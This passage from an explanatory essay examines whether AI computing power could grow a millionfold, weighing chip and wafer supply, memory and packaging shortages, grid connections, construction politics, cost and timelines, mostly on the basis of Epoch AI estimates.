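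None of this applies to computations that can run separately. A laboratory can screen a million molecules, run a weather model from 100 starting points or set thousands of AI agents to work on different problems without any chip having to wait for a distant one. Much of reinforcement learning works the same way, since a model can make many attempts at once. A millionfold increase in the world's chips would therefore be useful even if no single run could grow that much. Long simulations would benefit less, because the time steps of an airflow or a folding protein have to run in order, as training batches do.

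### Chips, memory and grid connections

The chips might be harder to obtain than the energy. Suppose each future chip did 207 times the work of an H100 on the same power. The computing power running at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 16 million H100s, so a million times as much would take about 77 billion of these future chips. About 60 chips of the H100's size fit on one silicon wafer, so if chips last five years, factories would have to process about 260 million wafers a year.

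According to Epoch AI, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could produce about 2.2 million wafers a year with its two most advanced processes in early 2024. Production would have to grow nearly 120-fold even if every wafer went into AI chips. Epoch AI expected advanced wafer production to grow by 5% to 20% a year. That growth would take 26 years at 20% a year and almost a century at 5%.

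AI chips have multiplied much faster than this because they started as a tiny share of production. The 2 million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the capacity of their manufacturing process. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the whole AI boom has relied on existing capacity that could be shifted to AI. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Once AI takes most of the advanced wafers, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as chipmakers build factories.

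Other parts ran short first. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, which a factory must join to the processor in a difficult process called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI identified memory and packaging as the main limits, and noted that memory makers were meeting demand largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory. The shortages persisted in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that the price of renting Nvidia's chips had risen by about 48% in a few months, and lists memory, power, grid connections and chip factories among the causes. When prices rise, part of any extra spending covers the increase instead of buying more computation.

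Better designs can get more from the same silicon, but not at a steady rate. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, says that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as much agentic inference as the older H200. The next generation is expected to add a further factor of only 2.2. These figures are calculated, and in a test with one real model, the GB300 achieved about half of what Epoch AI had predicted.

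For electricity, the grid takes longer to build than the power stations. Developers can complete a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a new transmission line in the US takes about ten, and a new plant waits about five years for permission to connect. Some companies therefore generate power on site. According to Ostrovsky, xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, then rose in nearby parts of Memphis. Data centres could also partly switch off when demand peaks. If they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% this way, the existing US grid could support another 76 GW of demand.

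Politics may slow construction too. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to track data centres of all kinds in the US. Developers began work on 8.4 GW of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 28% less than in the previous quarter. Construction starts rebounded in October, the second-busiest month on record, so the drop may mean little. But nine states, with 41% of the country's planned capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause.

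### Money and time

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or 2.6 of the six orders of magnitude in a millionfold increase. The chips and buildings for it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The cost of going further depends heavily on whether a single training run or the whole stock of computing power grows. According to Epoch AI, one of the largest AI data centres has a capacity of 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. If that price held while chips became 207 times as efficient, the 160 GW needed for a training run a million times larger than Grok 4's would cost about $5 trillion. Altman reportedly tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024. Investors and chipmakers did not take him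 seriously, but the world economy could afford a sum of that size. Increasing the whole stock a millionfold would require 145 TW and cost $4.6 quadrillion, about 40 years of the world's present output.

Nobody could pay $4.6 quadrillion out of today's economy. Epoch AI points out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace most of them would justify investing trillions and might make the economy grow ten times as fast. After a few decades of such growth, the millionfold increase might be affordable. But AI would have to transform the economy before the increase arrived, so the extra computing power could not be what made that transformation possible.

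Large projects also take longer to complete. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's investment in computing adds about a year between the decision to build and the first results. Renting chips takes almost no time and buying them about six months. A data centre takes one to two years, and a new factory for advanced chips four to five. Investors who are unsure of the returns will usually wait for the results of one step before paying for the next. On this reasoning, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing in about 2035, five years later than its growth in 2025 implied.

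The delays may be shorter than this, as xAI's 122-day project suggests, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI reports that spending on computing is still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while growth in new computing capacity worldwide has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could still take a larger share.

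Training runs have also grown because they last longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which longer runs contribute a factor of 1.5 a year, more chips 1.7 and faster chips 1.4. If runs stop getting longer, the other two factors multiply computing power by 2.4 a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 16 years.

If spending stopped growing, a millionfold increase would take about 35 years at the recent rate of improvement in computation per dollar, or 40 if computation per dollar doubled every two years, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024. But the price of electricity would stop the improvement long before that. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free and 207 times as efficient, the same computation would cost about $15 instead of $33,000. At the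 recent rate, that gain of about 2,200-fold would take roughly 20 years. To get a million times the computation from conventional chips on a fixed budget, a laboratory would also need electricity to become about 450 times cheaper.
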